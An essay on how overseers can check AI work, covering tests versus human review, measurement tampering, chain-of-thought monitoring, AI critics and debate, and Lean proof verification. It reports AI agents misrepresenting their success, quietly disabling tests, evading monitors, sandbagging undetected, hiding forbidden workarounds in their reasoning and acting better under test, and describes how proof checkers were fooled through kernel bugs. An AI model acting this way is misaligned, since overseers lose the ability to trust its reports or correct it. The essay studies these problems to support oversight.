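METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent passed all the tests the developers had written for the task, which it could not see. Researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not do its main job correctly. By METR's rough estimate, a submission that passed still needed 26 minutes of human work on average, a third of the time the original task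 had taken.

METR excluded several other runs in which the agent found the human solution online. Copied code may work, but passing the tests with it is no evidence that the agent can solve a problem nobody has solved yet.

The 2025 reviewers were METR's own staff, and the sample was small. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models. The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real programming issues, and nearly all had passed its automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, and METR used this figure to adjust for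 inconsistency in human review. After the adjustment, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed faults in how the program behaved. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers' review is a noisy form of inspection, since they also rejected many human patches that had previously been accepted. Their complaints about style still matter, because badly written code takes longer to change. A test run today cannot measure that extra time, but an overseer could record how long later changes take.

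The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR does not conclude that AI agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every correct solution. METR's maintainers looked at some failed patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one issue.

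### Harm, delay and hidden quality

An outcome check detects harm by letting it happen. If a program does harm once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 trials will cause three harms on average. That may be acceptable if the harm is a wrongly deleted record that the overseer can restore from a backup, but not if the program publishes private messages. The overseer can limit the harm by running the program first on a copy of the system and then with a few real users. But some failures appear only at full scale, and in alignment research nobody can safely observe some of the failures that matter most.

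Other effects arrive too late to help with the decision. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for AI systems that carry out long scientific and technical investigations, and found that for many important problems the definitive result was unavailable or might take months or years. In those cases they score a substitute. For example, they use laboratory measurements, which are hidden from the AI, instead of a treatment's eventual benefit in living bodies. Because an AI could exploit such a substitute, they disqualify any run in which the answers have leaked to the AI.

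A substitute is useful only to the extent that it tracks the effect that matters, and the overseer needs some evidence from past cases that it does. With a business strategy, the overseer can instead ask the AI to predict in writing what will happen in six weeks if its plan is sound. A failed prediction is a useful warning, but a successful one is weaker evidence, especially if the AI predicted something that would have happened anyway.

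Some qualities stay hidden however long the overseer waits. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence" qualities in 1973, meaning ones that buyers cannot cheaply judge even after using the product. One of their examples was appendix removal, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Car repairs raise the same problem, since the customer can see that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. A seller who diagnoses the fault and does the repair can therefore sell more work than the customer needs.

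An AI that recommends and carries out maintenance is in the same position as that seller. Suppose it replaces 1,000 machine parts that it predicts will fail soon, and none of the new parts fails. The same thing would have happened if the old parts had been fine. If the overseer leaves 100 randomly chosen flagged parts in place and only two fail within a year, most of the replacements were probably unnecessary. It shows how often the AI is right, but not whether any particular part needed replacing. The overseer can make this comparison only where leaving a bad part in place is safe.

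### Good behaviour during tests

The calculation for rare harms assumes that trials resemble real use. An AI that can recognise a test may break this assumption by behaving well only during tests. In November 2026 METR's *Notes* summarised a study of 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. A model that notices a fake setting has the information it would need to behave better in tests than in real use, though these results do not prove that models do this.

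If an AI behaves well in every test but badly in 1% of real tasks, even 3,000 tests will not expose the problem. The overseer can do better by checking a random sample of real tasks after the AI has finished them, so that the AI cannot know which ones will be checked. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad case, though the harm may already have happened by the time the overseer finds it.

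This problem mainly affects agents and software that can respond to their surroundings. It does not arise with a fixed answer such as the factors of 8051, because their product is the same in a test as in real use.

### Tampering with the measurement

An AI can also leave the outcome bad but change what the overseer sees. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI manipulates several measurements so that it seems to have achieved a result. Developers who train an AI on outcomes may reward this by accident, because a convincing fake gets the same reward as a real success.

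In one of the paper's four datasets, short computer programs put a diamond in a vault and then let a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code for the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still safe. Using several measurements therefore protects the overseer only if the AI cannot influence all of them.

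Roger and colleagues tried to train language models to tell real successes from faked ones. The training data included simple cases in which the measurements were known to be correct and harder ones in which some might be false. One method used cases where the measurements disagreed, since these may be failed attempts at tampering. It worked best, though still far from perfectly, on stories in which an AI with a profit target might deceive an auditor who checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses transactions.

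On a fourth dataset, which contained computer functions and their tests, no method did much better than simple baselines. That dataset is less relevant to deliberate tampering, because its faulty functions happen to pass their tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The researchers constructed the false successes themselves in all four datasets, so the study could not show how often an AI would tamper in practice.

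More recently, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them. If the 2% misrepresentation rate holds and sessions are independent, an overseer who relies on the agent's own report in 50 sessions has about a 64% chance of receiving at least one seriously misleading report.

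An overseer can prevent the simplest ways of faking a pass by keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them and personally running them on the finished code. The overseer should also check that the tested code is the code customers will use, since an agent with access to both could submit one version for testing and install another.

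## What can be learned by reading the AI's reasoning?

An overseer who cannot wait for results, or who suspects that the AI tampered with the measurement, can instead read the AI's argument for the result or the record of its work. The argument can be sound regardless of how the AI found it, but the work record can reveal a shortcut that the AI left out of the argument.

### The argument and the work record

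Suppose the AI that changed the data pipeline explains that some customers write the day before the month. The old program always read the month first, so it read 04/03 as April 3 when the customer meant March 4. The new program chooses the order according to the customer's country. The overseer can check this by following one date through both versions of the rule. If the explanation is right, it doesn't matter whether the AI worked out the fault or found it by trying changes at random.

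Whether to believe the AI's other claim, that errors fell from 4% of records to 3%, depends on how the AI collected the data. Suppose the work record lists 40 changes, each tested on a new sample of 1,000 records, and the AI reported only the best result. If the true error rate is 4%, a useless change has about a 6% chance of producing 30 errors or fewer in its sample. With 40 useless changes, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. The AI's report of 30 errors in 1,000 records would be true but weak evidence that the change helped, and the overseer would need the work record to know that.

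An overseer can check a complete proof without knowing how the AI found it, because every step is written out. For a claim based on data, the overseer needs to know how the AI reached it, because any tests the AI ran but did not report affect how strong the evidence from the reported test is. How the AI reached its result also matters to an overseer who wants to know whether it would do as well next time.

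### How much effort reading takes

The time it takes to read a piece of work can grow faster than its length, because the reader has to consider how the parts affect each other. A 200-line script contains 19,900 pairs of lines that could interact, and a 400-line script contains 79,800. Good programmers divide their code into separate parts so that a reader can ignore most of these pairs.

In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) use "vibe researching" to mean research in which a person gives directions in plain language and AI agents do most of the work. They claim that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the logic before judging it, while the author already understands it from having written the script. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that the reviewer does nearly as much mental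 work as the author would.

Their explanation is that, once a plan is fixed, the effort needed to produce something grows roughly with its length. The effort needed to check it grows with both its length and the depth of the reasoning behind it, because a reader who skips a level of that reasoning can miss errors that compound.

Feng and Liu offer no measurements, and their argument leaves out the effort of finding the plan. If a programmer plans a routine script in 10 minutes and writes it in 50, a reader who needs an hour to follow it has saved no time. If a mathematician spends 100 hours on approaches that fail and 10 hours writing up the one that works, a reader who needs 20 hours to follow it has spent less than a fifth as long. Their claim is therefore plausible for routine work, but much less so for work whose main difficulty is finding the solution.

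### Nine mathematicians and one proof

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model showed that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged to give at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

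A reader can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand, but to check this result, someone has to read the proof, which uses advanced algebraic number theory. Counting pairs in one arrangement isn't enough, because the conjecture is about growth as n increases.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe reading the original proof. Their 19-page paper contains a simplified proof and separate comments by nine mathematicians. OpenAI staff had asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check the original because he knew the relevant number theory. He writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. Victor Wang thinks checking went fairly smoothly because the whole argument takes only a few pages for someone with one or two semesters of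 graduate study in algebraic number theory. He adds that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

Someone with Litt's background could therefore probably have decided alone whether to accept the proof. An overseer in Gowers's position would first have had to learn the subject or find someone who knew it. OpenAI's staff knew whom to ask, which also takes some expertise. The text was also easier to read than the model's first version because people had improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

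The group confirmed the proof, and Sawin simplified it by noticing that the construction needs only one ordinary prime number where the model had used many. The group also traced ideas in the proof to earlier papers, and Melanie Matchett Wood criticises the AI's paper for not citing such work properly. Wang writes that the chain of thought probably shows the model using papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The use of earlier work matters for judging the proof's originality, but not its correctness. OpenAI published the full proof but only an abridged version of the chain of thought, so outsiders can check the proof more thoroughly than they can check how the model found it.

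Wood also believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. If she is right, reading the proof saved this group little effort. But they spent their time understanding and improving the proof as well as checking it, and Litt's check was quick. Her comparison assumes that they would have known to look for a counterexample, but most experts believed the conjecture, and Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

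Wood's warning about future proofs is more important for an overseer. The success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof, and she expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

### Errors that readers make

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without specialist knowledge can check an AI's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a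 final judgement. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right.

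Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But the increase in confidence does not prove bias. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 20% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should then raise their confidence to 79%, and will sometimes do so for a wrong answer. If research would expose 80% of wrong answers, they should raise it to 94%. A reader who greatly overestimates how many wrong answers their research would expose will therefore become far too confident. The participants' comments suggest this happened, since some treated finding no contradiction as strong support for the AI.

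Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. They suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. If the AI is right 75% of the time, both on the questions a person can answer and on those they can't, someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the AI's for the rest would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%. That person would outperform the AI without catching any errors by reading its reasoning.

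Experts miss errors too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on most of the flaws. AI models had to decide whether each solution was flawed and identify the error, and another model judged whether it was the error in the notes. Human experts did the same task for some of the datasets. The table gives the share of errors that they and the best model identified.

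| Material | Human readers | Errors identified by humans | Errors identified by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | One clinician | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a Python program is correct | Expert programmers | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | Expert programmers | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 85% | 82% |
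| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 87% | 87% |

The medical comparison puts people at a disadvantage because it relies on one clinician and the researchers chose the questions adversarially. Experts also often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, particularly in the third row, so some of the "missed" errors may be differences of opinion. The third row still identifies a real danger, because a correct conclusion makes bad reasoning harder to notice, and an overseer who accepts the reasoning may rely on it again where it gives the wrong answer.

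### Does the chain of thought show the real reasoning?

Ordinary software can log an AI's tool calls, but the model itself writes its chain of thought, which may not match how it reached the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that the model actually performed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful, and each needs a different test:

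- The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. To test for this, researchers add something that sways the answer, such as a hint, and see whether the chain of thought mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that it performs while writing, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers alter the text and see whether the answers get worse in the way they would expect.
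- The model may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance falls.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. In most of them, the chain of thought did not mention the hint, so an overseer reading it would have seen what looked like independent reasoning.

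*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives a more favourable result. In that study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another AI then predicts the model's decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

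NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that an explanation delivers. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it delivers 5 of the possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The conclusions were the same when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

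However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting AIs to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that sex affected the decision.

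### Finding misbehaviour in the work record

An overseer may not need a complete account of the AI's reasoning if the text reveals the misbehaviour that matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues called monitoring the chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They argued that on hard enough tasks, models have to use the chain of thought as working memory, so at least some of the important reasoning should appear there.

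The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra often asked the user for permission to do something, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its chain of thought shows that it had recognised the messages as automated. Without that text, the overseer could have mistaken the behaviour for an honest misunderstanding.

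OpenAI also measures how much a chain of thought reveals. One model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question may be whether a hint or other change affected the first model's answer, which steps it took, or whether the result has some property, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

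In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions. But Astra's chain of thought revealed less than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, and for several tasks the gap closed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length. The gap remained for health questions in which a patient's opinion had influenced the answer but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while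 Sol more openly described bypassing the rule.

OpenAI's monitor was another AI, so these scores do not show how well a person would do. A person might recognize a euphemism that fooled the monitor, but no reader can find evidence in an empty chain of thought.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of steganography and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that do not require a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that kind of reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

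Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can make the problem worse by teaching a model to hide such reasoning. Many overseers also cannot read the full reasoning, because developers withhold it out of concern that competitors will train on it or that it contains dangerous information.

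A chain of thought is more useful to an overseer for rejecting work than for accepting it. If the AI writes that it plans to discard the hardest records, the overseer has good reason to inspect the code for that step. Finding no such plan is weak evidence that the AI kept those records, especially if the chain of thought is short.

### Critiques written by an AI

An overseer can ask another AI to look for flaws and then check only the flaws it reports. The main reason to expect this to work is Christiano's point that a real flaw is usually easy to confirm. The FindTheFlaws results also give some support, since in several subjects the best models found more errors than the human readers did.

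Suppose an overseer has 100 solutions, 20 of which are flawed. A critic correctly identifies the flaw in 16 of them and reports an imaginary flaw in 8 of the 80 sound ones. The overseer has 24 reported flaws to check instead of 100 complete solutions. If they judge all 24 correctly, they will accept 84 solutions, including the 4 whose flaws the critic missed. The false pass rate is 4/20, or 20%, however carefully the overseer reads the critiques.

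A critic may notice that a solution is flawed but blame the wrong step. An overseer who checks that step will find nothing wrong with it, and may then accept the flawed solution. In Recchia and colleagues' tests on science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at telling whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error.

This kind of help did little for the readers in the confirmation bias study. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers. That group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%. Both experiments used models from 2023, and today's models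 would probably write better critiques but also more convincing defences of wrong answers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Critiques help only if the critic can find the flaw. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. They found that a dishonest debater can argue for a false conclusion through a long series of steps that each look plausible. Its opponent may know that at least one step must be wrong without being able to say which.

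Suppose, for example, that an AI claims a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes that nobody knows. The AI argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. A critic objects, so the AI splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, and the critic has to say which. They repeat this until one number is left, which the overseer tests by division.

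Reaching a single candidate divisor takes about 1,660 rounds. A critic that cannot factor the number has to guess in each round, and will almost certainly end at a candidate that is not a divisor. The overseer will then see the objection fail, although the critic was right that the argument was wrong.

In this example the overseer could use a quick primality test, but most subjects have no such test. The overseer also can't rely on a critic's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any sound argument.

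Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the process repeats with that smaller claim until they reach one the overseer can judge directly. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of many small ranges a slight chance of containing a divisor. If the prover does not know the factors either, it cannot pick out a range where this estimate is badly wrong.

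They prove that under certain conditions an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The argument from ranges is unstable because a single divisor anywhere overturns it. An honest prover whose number is prime would therefore need a different argument, and some true claims may have no stable argument. The overseer would then have to reject good work or accept it on other grounds. The proof also requires the overseer to judge the smallest claims reliably and both AIs to argue close to as well as they can.

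Stability matters even when an overseer reads an argument without a debate. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. So if the conclusion depends on every step, finding each one convincing is not enough to justify accepting the conclusion. An overseer who cannot have a proof assistant check the steps can ask the AI for a shorter argument, or for a second one that shares no steps with the first.

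## Can a machine read the argument for the overseer?

If the producer writes an argument in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every step. The overseer no longer has to follow the proof, but still has to know that the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, a mathematical statement works like a data type in programming, and a proof is a program that builds something of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a program that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns it in reverse order. Lean checks that the program returns the right type, much as other programming languages reject code that puts text where a number should go.

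A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes this check. Longer proofs usually rely on tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't normally get an invalid one accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same applies to an AI that guesses at proofs. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this differs from having one AI check another's work, because AI models are statistical and the kernel follows fixed logical rules.

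Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes the resulting division of labour, in which the program checks the proof and a person checks that the statement was translated correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Claude's Lean proof of it runs to 13 million lines. Miranda argues that checking a translated statement takes far less work than checking a proof, but warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

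### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. This function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread.

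On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof he had found with Claude. It has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it all. Alpöge admits that it uses methods he does not fully understand, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

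The developers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, using four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The answers are in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Is the statement right?

Lean will accept a badly worded statement as long as its grammar is correct. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would probably be noticed, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

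Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain how the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have been trivially false. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean needs a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. If that value had been 0, and the statement had not excluded s = 1, an AI could have disproved the formal statement without showing anything about prime numbers.

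Alpöge's proof uses Mathlib's existing statement, so he and Claude did not choose the wording. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. An overseer can read it in a minute, but it depends on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, and few people would check all of those themselves.

Many theorems have no such ready-made statement. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is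 Axiom's proof. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a group, since the theorem would then be false, but no evidence against one so broad that every group fits it.

### Does the code compile?

Lean compiles the proof by checking every file, and it reports an error if it cannot accept one. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors and produced the same export, a file containing the raw proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a further test, recorded in a log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. In that test, a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export exactly.

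One person can repeat this step, given a powerful enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory compiling the code. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling Lean code can run other programs, including ones that delete files.

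### Does the code prove that statement?

A large library could prove a different theorem under the expected name or change the meaning of the notation. To rule this out, the communities wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in this file.

Someone also has to check what the proof assumes. A producer can add an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof, and could even add the Riemann hypothesis as one. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland's list for Alpöge's five main theorems contained only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tried to use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful way to look for mistakes in the definitions.

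Lean's manual sets out four levels of checking. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, for which the everyday check is not enough.

| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Gaps or extra axioms in earlier results that the theorem uses |
| Listing the axioms | The proof has no gaps and no extra axioms | Code that slips in results the kernel never checked |
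| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the stored proofs when it runs through them again | Deliberately corrupted files, or code that changes what the statement means |
| comparator | The kernel accepts an exported proof of the overseer's own statement | Kernel bugs, an escape from the sandbox, or a mistake in the overseer's statement |

### Is the proof valid?

The last step is to check the proof itself with programs that the producer cannot influence. The communities ran several checkers on the export, which contains the proof as data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The checkers included Lean's official kernel and independent programs written in other languages. According to Head Topics, one of these, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. On November 22, two more full checks with the official kernel were still running, though the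 kernel had already accepted each module separately.

Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, offer a stronger guarantee. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. The proof addresses possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as mistakes in a particular program.

An overseer working alone could repeat the last three steps. They could also skip compiling the code and use another person's export, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplies the file. A formal proof is a witness, like the factors of 8051, in that a program can check the export in minutes even though Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks. But the overseer would still rely on the experts who vetted Mathlib's definitions and on the people who wrote and verified the checkers.

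### Bugs in the checker

In 2026 researchers found several bugs in Lean, some with help from AI. On July 22 Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found using GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected.

A second bug was more serious. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of how Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel accepted. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the bug report, but according to the July 28 release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even against comparator. Nanoda did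 not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

The usual argument for running several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is more reassuring about accidental errors than about a producer who can study every checker and combine their faults. Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche because of that second risk. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

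Bugs outside the kernel can still fool someone who trusts what the screen shows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. The security firm used it to make the editor display blue tick marks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

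Many AI-generated results come with both a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a machine to check. The Lean proof can be valid even when the argument in the paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)².

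Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In one step, the paper bounds a function's size using four more derivatives of another function than the result requires, but the Lean code uses five, so the paper claims a stronger result there than the code proves. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

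An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore such a mismatch, because the Lean proof settles that, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't ignore it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is in general even harder than deciding whether programs halt. This limit matters less for a single text, since the overseer can ask the author to clarify an ambiguous sentence.

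### OpenAI's October release

When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, it left most of the checking to its readers. The papers cover 372 groups of related results, and about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI described the papers as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. It also revised 14 others, in some cases by repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These corrections are a poor guide to the overall error rate, because nobody had checked all the papers. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*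 (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

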